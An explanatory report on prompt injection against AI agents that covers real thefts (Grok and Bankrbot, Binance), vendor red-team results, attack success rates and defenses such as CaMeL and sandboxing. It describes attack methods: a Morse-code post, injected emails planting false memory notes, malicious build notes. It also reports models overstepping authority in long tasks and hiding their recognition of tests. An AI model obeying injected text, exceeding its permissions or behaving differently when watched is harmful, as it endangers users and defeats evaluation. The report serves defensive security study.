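EchoLeak, Comet and Vendy were demonstrations by researchers, but in May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to steal money. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet. The entry, which is an AI-generated summary, attributes the loss to weak wallet permissions and weak controls on prompts.

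The role of AI is less clear in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's investigation. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and later sent a coding test that contained malware.

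On October 20, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied the first wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's internal AI tool was the only new element of the theft and that no other step required a model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI makes hacking much easier. The two claims are compatible, since Segal was talking about Binance's tool and Zhao about attackers in general. Zhao's remark is not evidence that this theft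 required AI. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in how people understand the fake interviews.

The theft could have happened without prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer can give an AI tool instructions as that employee, and nothing marks those instructions as an outsider's. Even a model with a perfect score on prompt injection tests would offer no protection, and a misuse test would help only if the requests looked harmful. Limiting what the tool could access would help more.

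Binance first suspended deposits and withdrawals and revoked the affected authorization, according to its *Security Incident Update*. It later rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

### Permissions, long sessions and memory

A test scenario usually gives the agent one task, a few tools and a single place where the attack can enter. During training, for example, the attacker, GPT-Red, could change one tool result or a small set of ordinary files, but not protected files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. This rule reflects what typical outsiders can do, and it prevents GPT-Red from winning through changes they couldn't make.

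If an agent has memory, an attack could cause harm long after the task in which it occurs. For example, an injected email might get the agent to save a false note, such as a new address for a supplier's invoices. Weeks later, the agent might read the note as part of its own records, with the original email no longer in view. A test that ends with the first task would count the attack as a failure because nothing harmful had happened yet.

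Permissions also vary more in practice than in tests. One company may connect an agent to a calendar, while another gives the same agent access to payroll, customer records and a public website. Each added connection can give an attacker a new way to reach the agent or get data out. A vendor can test common combinations, but not every one that customers will create.

### OpenAI's always-on Dots

OpenAI's Dots, announced in September 2026, have many of these features. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work across email, Slack and text messages, and can delegate work to other agents. OpenAI ran extra tests because Dots work proactively, which makes them more likely to come across new emails and other outside text.

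In the first test, each Dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. The attacker knew the Dot's task, its tools and the rules on when it must ask for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded across 100 runs. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the Dots often flagged suspicious requests and asked or notified the user.

As with Claude's zero in the browser tests, the true rate could be above zero. By the same calculation, up to about 3% of such runs could include at least one successful attack.

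In a second test, GPT-Red revised a single email after each failure. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 separate attack chains, again without success. Each attempt ran in a fresh session that contained none of the earlier attack emails. The test therefore didn't cover an attacker who slowly builds trust with the same Dot, or one whose early failures make the Dot more cautious.

Human testers found weaknesses when they posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents in realistic workspaces with invented data. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and the testers failed to get data sent to outside email accounts. But early tests showed that Dots needed to handle sensitive disclosures and requests for confirmation better. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which reduced the problems in the scenarios it retested.

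Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI judged that acceptable because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps. They were also often hard to reproduce. The automated tests recorded no successes in more than 19,000 attempts, but the remaining vulnerabilities show that this result depended heavily on the kind of attack. Human testers could combine apps and impersonate people in ways that a single email can't.

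Long-running work also led to mistakes when no attacker was involved. In one test, a Dot did a series of related tasks, and the limits of its authority often changed without the user saying so. It made moderately serious breaches of those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches.

If ten tasks simply gave the Dot twice as many chances to overstep as five, the rate would rise to

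$$1-(1-0.086)^2\approx 16.5\%.$$

The observed rate is slightly higher. The Dot may become more error-prone as work accumulates, or the difference may be chance. In either case, a result from a single short task would understate how often a Dot oversteps in a week of work. One of the errors OpenAI describes, carrying information between unrelated tasks, could also help an attacker who can reach only one of those tasks.

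Dots did better when the change was explicit, passing all 17 cases in which permissions changed partway through a task. With so few cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

### Why tests can overstate or understate the risk

Like the attackers in Google's tests of Gemini, GPT-Red has advantages that an outside attacker lacks. It typically has access to the user's latest message, and sometimes to everything the defending agent did after an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that attacks in one of its GPT-Red exercises succeed more often than they would for real attackers, because the exercise leaves out the product's safeguards.

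Real attackers also risk discovery. Suppose someone emails the same injection to many people. Each copy has a chance $s$ of succeeding and a chance $q$ of leading someone to report it. On average, the first report comes after $1/q$ copies. If the vendor could block the attack at that moment, the expected number of successes would be about

$$\frac{s}{q}.$$

With a success rate of 0.1% and a 1% chance of a report, the attacker would get one victim in every ten campaigns. If the chance of a report fell to 0.01%, the same attack would get ten victims per campaign. Concealment can therefore matter as much as the success rate, which supports Gray Swan's decision to require concealment in its second competition.

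Vendors can't always block an attack so quickly. Perplexity's fix was still incomplete almost four weeks after Brave's report. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, although it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaw.

Tests can also understate the risk, because attackers choose their targets. An attacker who can identify the companies with weak setups will succeed far more often than an average success rate suggests. The Binance thieves spent months learning who worked on the company's wallets. With similar effort, an attacker could also learn which AI tools a company uses and what those tools can access.

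The two errors don't cancel out, because a test may greatly overstate the danger of a mass email written by a stranger who gets no feedback, yet understate the danger to a company with an unusual setup and a lot of money. To correct for either error, a vendor would need data from real use, including how many injections its products encounter and how many succeed.

### Models that recognize tests

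A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being tested more often than any model Apollo had evaluated before, and named Apollo in its reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, raised a related concern about Claude Opus 4.6, that testers learn less from an artificial trap if the model can recognize it. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the full extent of the problem, because an examination of the inner workings of Anthropic's Mythos showed that it recognized tests and adjusted its behavior with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

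Removing examples that show awareness of testing from the training data may not solve the problem either. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a small training run in which researchers first filtered out such examples, but awareness still rose during the training that followed.

Researchers have started to measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identifies internal activity linked to test awareness in open-weight models, then strengthens or weakens it to see how performance on safety tasks changes. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports that, in about 32,000 runs of six models, whether a prompt looked like an evaluation or real use predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' written reasoning did. This correlation doesn't establish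 that test recognition caused the changes.

Neither study measured prompt injection. In a prompt injection test, a model that suspects it is being tested could score better because it is warier, or worse if it decides that no real person can be harmed and follows the injected instruction.

It is also hard to tell why a model resisted, because a clumsy injection is a sign of both an attack and a test. A model that mentions a test and resists the attack may have resisted even if it hadn't suspected a test. A better experiment would keep the injection fixed and change only the signs of a test around it, such as invented company names or an unnaturally tidy inbox. With an open-weight model, researchers could also weaken the internal activity linked to test awareness and check whether the same attack succeeds more often.

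### What live bug bounties add

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its products. When the bounty covers a live product, participants attack the version customers use, with its real permissions, memory and display code. They can also combine small flaws in different parts of the product. For example, the researchers who found EchoLeak combined an undetected injection, an incomplete link filter and an overly permissive Teams service. None of these flaws alone would have leaked the data without the user clicking anything.

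Outsiders can also check whether a fix works. Brave tested Comet repeatedly and found that Perplexity's first fix and its later one were both incomplete. A vendor that reran only the original attack could have missed these gaps.

But a bounty doesn't produce a success rate, since people rarely record the attacks that fail. A fall in reports could mean the product has become safer, the reward is too low, or the best researchers have moved on. Participants also normally have to attack their own accounts and avoid harming real users, so they can't measure how many other users would fall victim to the same malicious email. A company could learn more by recording how many hours experienced testers need to find each new flaw, and whether that number rises from one version to the next.

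## Why some attacks still work after more training

By September 2026, attackers rarely succeeded against the most resistant models on Gray Swan's benchmark, and most of the remaining successes were in computer use. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Claude Fable 5.1 in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. These percentages are based on only five successful attacks.

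The successes may also come from very few scenarios. The overall rate of 1.0% across 37 scenarios implies that about eight of them involved computer use. If, in one of those eight, attackers had a one-in-three chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, and they never succeeded in the other seven, the average would be about 4.1%.

### The scenario that still breaks

This concentration is clearer in the results for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's July computer-use test, all of Shade's roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, its success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and 0.54% on average across all 14. An attacker making ten attempts in that scenario would have a 54% chance of at least one success, while the average would suggest about 5%.

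The other 13 scenarios may still be vulnerable. If the attempts are independent, no successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

Anthropic's probes reduced the 15 successes to about seven. When Anthropic repeated the test for its September system card, it found five successes both with and without probes, again in a single scenario each time. It has not said whether this was the same scenario as in July, though that seems likely.

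The September results also correct an error. Gray Swan had labeled some of its July coding and computer-use runs of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 "without thinking" when the models were thinking. With thinking actually turned off, 3.57% of computer-use attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in each of four scenarios. Thinking therefore makes more difference to Opus 5's resistance in computer use than the July figures suggested.

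Anthropic has not described the scenario that still breaks, so its cause has to be inferred from other results.

### When an older model answers

Some attacks on a new model succeed because Anthropic's classifiers pass the request to an older model, as they sometimes did on Gray Swan's benchmark.

In the September coding test, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 and broke 31 of 40 scenarios. But Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and no attack succeeded in any of them. In the browser test, an older model answered in place of the newer one during 16% of attempts. Those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

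Training the newest model further can't prevent these failures. Anthropic would have to replace the older model or change when the classifiers invoke it. The company says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Fable 5.1's perfect record on the requests it answered is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers had already filtered those requests. An injection that asks for something resembling a cyberattack may trigger the switch, which would leave Fable 5.1 with the milder attacks.

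Fallback can't explain every remaining success, though. Opus 4.8 answered none of Sonnet 5's requests in the September coding test, yet attacks still succeeded in seven scenarios. The July computer-use test had no fallback, and Opus 5 still failed in one scenario.

### Instructions that an agent should follow

Models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, which is the most common explanation for prompt injection. This explains why a model has no hard barrier against an injected instruction, but not why Opus 5 resisted every attack in 13 scenarios and failed in another, since it received a single stream in all 14.

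Prompt injection is also hard to resist because some instructions in outside text are legitimate. A programmer who asks an agent to test a project usually wants it to follow the project's build notes. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would be safe from malicious instructions in the build notes, but it couldn't test the project as asked.

In an example from Willison (2026), the notes for a software package include an instruction to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper program steals data, but the attack would be hard to catch because many legitimate projects require a similar step. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

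The problem is easy to state precisely. Suppose an honest project and a malicious one contain identical notes, and an agent that sees only the notes follows them with probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{follows}\mid\text{honest})=P(\text{follows}\mid\text{malicious})=q.$$

No amount of training can raise one of these probabilities to 100% and lower the other to zero. The agent needs other information, such as who published the helper program or what its code does. A safeguard could also let the program run but block its access to the network.

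An attack can work without any malicious instruction. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode relied on downloaded files that changed what otherwise ordinary code did. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. Training a model to ignore injected instructions would therefore not have helped. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

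It isn't known how many of the remaining successes depend on requests that look legitimate. Dziemian and colleagues designed the harmful action in each scenario of their competition to be related to the user's task, such as adding a security hole to code that the agent was already fixing. They left it to future work to vary how closely the two are related. A test that varied only how close they are would show whether attacks that resemble the user's task are the ones that survive training.

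### Attacks outside the training data

Training can cover only a finite set of attacks, so an attacker can keep searching for one it missed. The best evidence that this matters comes from a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran the original and stronger versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. All results are with thinking on.

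| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 86.87%, 40 | 34.09%, 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Some of those requests went to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison because none of its requests went to an older model in the earlier test. The success rate against it rose about 65-fold, from 0.3% to 19.47%. The earlier rates were low partly because the models were strong and partly because the earlier attacker was limited.

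Gray Swan optimized the stronger attacker on the test scenarios, so Anthropic treats the results as a stress test rather than an estimate of real risk. Even so, the attacks existed before anyone found them, and the earlier test gave little sign of how many there were.

Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in the stronger test, and none of the attacks in them succeeded. Its training may cover a wider range of attacks. The result could also reflect which requests the classifiers let through, as in the earlier test. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

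The probes blocked about 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about 19% of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. A more resistant model may stop the obvious attacks by itself, leaving mainly those that the probes also tend to miss. If so, the benefits of better training and better probes overlap and don't simply multiply.

Fixing one gap can also open another. After Apollo Research attacked auto mode's action classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, mostly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the earlier version had missed 12 of 100 attacks, the new one would miss about eight, including two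 that were previously caught. This is a clear improvement, but an attacker who had kept failed attacks would have a reason to try them again.

### Are screens harder to defend?

Fable 5.1's results suggest that computer use is harder to defend than coding or tool use. Opus 4.6 also had a higher failure rate in computer use (17.8%) than in coding (0%), but the attacks were different because only the computer-use test had the stronger attacker by then. VentureBeat incorrectly described the two results as the same attack moved to a different setting.

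The order reversed once testers had a stronger attacker for coding too. In September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios but in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. The ranking of surfaces therefore depends partly on how strong an attacker testers have built for each one.

Two other results support the idea that attacks are harder to stop when agents work through a screen. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models had higher failure rates on browser tasks in the test Trajectory Labs ran for the company. In September, with thinking on, probes reduced the earlier attacker's success rate by 70% to 85% in coding, depending on the model, but by at most 35% in computer use.

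The difference has at least two plausible explanations. A developer can label a web page as untrusted when it arrives as text, but a screenshot may show the user's own documents next to a stranger's message, and one label on the whole image doesn't separate them. A browser agent also gives an attacker who influences it many ways to do harm, as Anthropic has noted, because it can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

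But training can also make models resist attacks that appear on screens. In the September browser test, where the attacks appeared in screenshots or page text, only 0.28% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 without safeguards. To measure how much the screen itself matters, a tester could give a model the same task and injection once as text and once as an image.

### What a small rate means at scale

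When Fable 5.1 itself answered on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time. If agents encountered a million such attacks, and each independently had that chance of succeeding, about 700 would succeed. The total would fall between 650 and 750 about 95% of the time.

Some real attempts are more likely to succeed than others, so the same average can describe a very different situation. Suppose one injected text in 700 works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still about 0.07%. But if an attacker picks one text at random and sends it to a million agents, it will almost always fail on all of them, and about one time in 700 it will succeed on about 500,000.

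An attacker who practiced on their own account would need about 1,400 attempts on average to find a text that works, and a program could make those attempts automatically. The text would then keep working on other people's agents until the vendor changed the model or added a safeguard that stopped it.

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the attack's text. At Opus 5's July rates, a million of Shade's attempts in the one vulnerable scenario would produce about 75,000 successes, while a million in the others might produce none. The average of 0.54% is therefore too low for users in the vulnerable scenario and too high for the rest.

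The 0.07% figure is also imprecise. With only four successes, the true average on this benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.19%, or about 200 to 1,900 successes per million. Most real injections are probably weaker than the benchmark's, and many products have safeguards that this test left out, so 700 isn't a forecast of how many people will be harmed. But it shows that a very low rate can leave many victims if an attack is easy to repeat.

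### Can the problem be solved?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. The agency advised them to reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it could do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

After Opus 5 came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

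A reader of Schneier's blog disputed the first claim, arguing that the paper behind it concerned jailbreaks and did not prove that prompt injection is unavoidable. The reader wrote that current models may always confuse trusted and untrusted text to some degree, but that a different architecture might not.

That objection is right about one kind of attack. If a model had truly separate channels for instructions and data, an agent asked to summarize an inbox could ignore every command in the emails. But separate channels wouldn't solve the build notes problem, because there the user wants the agent to act on an outsider's text. Someone still has to decide which outsiders to trust, and that decision can be wrong under any architecture.

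Another commenter, Clive Robinson, argued that filters can never stop every injection, because two parties who share knowledge an observer lacks can always communicate without the observer understanding them. An attacker could therefore encode an instruction that the agent can read and the filter can't. This is a good argument against relying on a filter less capable than the model it protects. It doesn't prove that attacks must succeed, because the model can read an instruction without following it.

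Several people at Anthropic were more optimistic in the summer of 2026. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cat Wu said of auto mode that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." When Anthropic published its tests of auto mode in August, Thariq Shihipar suggested that the article could have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta."

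Willison, who coined that phrase, wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted that 2026 would bring a security disaster involving coding agents, and said he would like to be proved wrong. Anthropic was also more cautious in its article than its staff were, writing that auto mode relies on classifiers and so does not eliminate risk.

The September results count against the most optimistic reading. Less than a month after the article on auto mode, Anthropic reported that the stronger attacker had broken all 40 coding scenarios for Opus 5, even with probes. Those runs did not include auto mode's check on actions, so they don't directly contradict Wu's claim. But they show that a well-trained model with one of auto mode's two layers can fail badly against a stronger attacker. In November, PromptArmor reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long business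 tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio.

Schneier's distinction fits this evidence best. Because of training, the attacks used in many tests now rarely or never succeed, but no result so far rules out successful attacks that testers haven't found.

### Limiting what outside text can cause

Another approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and to design the software so that a successful injection can do little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

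Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the five latest emails and send the summary to a manager. In CaMeL, the planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarized, and sends the summary to the manager. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. If an email contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, it may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything.

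The core guarantee is that outside text can't change the program. If $u$ is the user's request, and $d$ and $d'$ are any two sets of emails, then

$$\text{program}(u,d)=\text{program}(u,d').$$

This guarantee holds however persuasive the injection is, because the planning model never reads it. An ordinary agent has no such guarantee because it chooses each step after reading the results of the previous one.

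Outside text can still affect the values the program uses. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a supplier's email, an attacker could supply a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, the software checks these records against a security policy. It might block the report if an outsider supplied the address, or ask the user to confirm.

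CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer. A malicious email could still make a summary false or cause it to omit an important deadline. Someone also has to write CaMeL's security policies, and if these require confirmation too often, users may approve requests out of habit.

The design also reduces what an agent can do. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL has particular trouble when which actions to take depends on the outside text, as when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email.

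A rough calculation shows why a company might still choose training. Over a million tasks, a seven-point drop means 70,000 more failures. If every task contained an injection and a trained model fell for 0.07% of them, there would be 700 successful attacks. CaMeL would be worthwhile only if the average attack did more damage than 100 failed tasks. The two rates come from different tests and different generations of models, so the ratio is only illustrative. A bank might easily accept the extra failures to prevent unauthorized transfers, but someone who uses an agent to plan dinners probably wouldn't. CaMeL's guarantee also matters more against a determined attacker, who could find a text that works far more often than 0.07% of the time.

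This approach reduces performance more in computer use, where an agent normally needs to look at the screen before each action. Foerster and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a complete plan before it sees the screen, with branches for what might appear. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks. An attacker still can't add steps to the plan, but may be able to push the agent into the wrong branch by changing what appears on a page. The researchers found that preventing this requires additional defenses.

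Simpler limits can also help. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to never approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user appears to have asked for it. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule works only if the classifier recognizes what a command does.

A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, doesn't depend on that recognition. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. These measures would limit the damage from the malicious helper program in Willison's example and from Rehberger's attack. CaMeL's separation of instructions from data would not be enough in either case if the user's request already included running the attacker's code.
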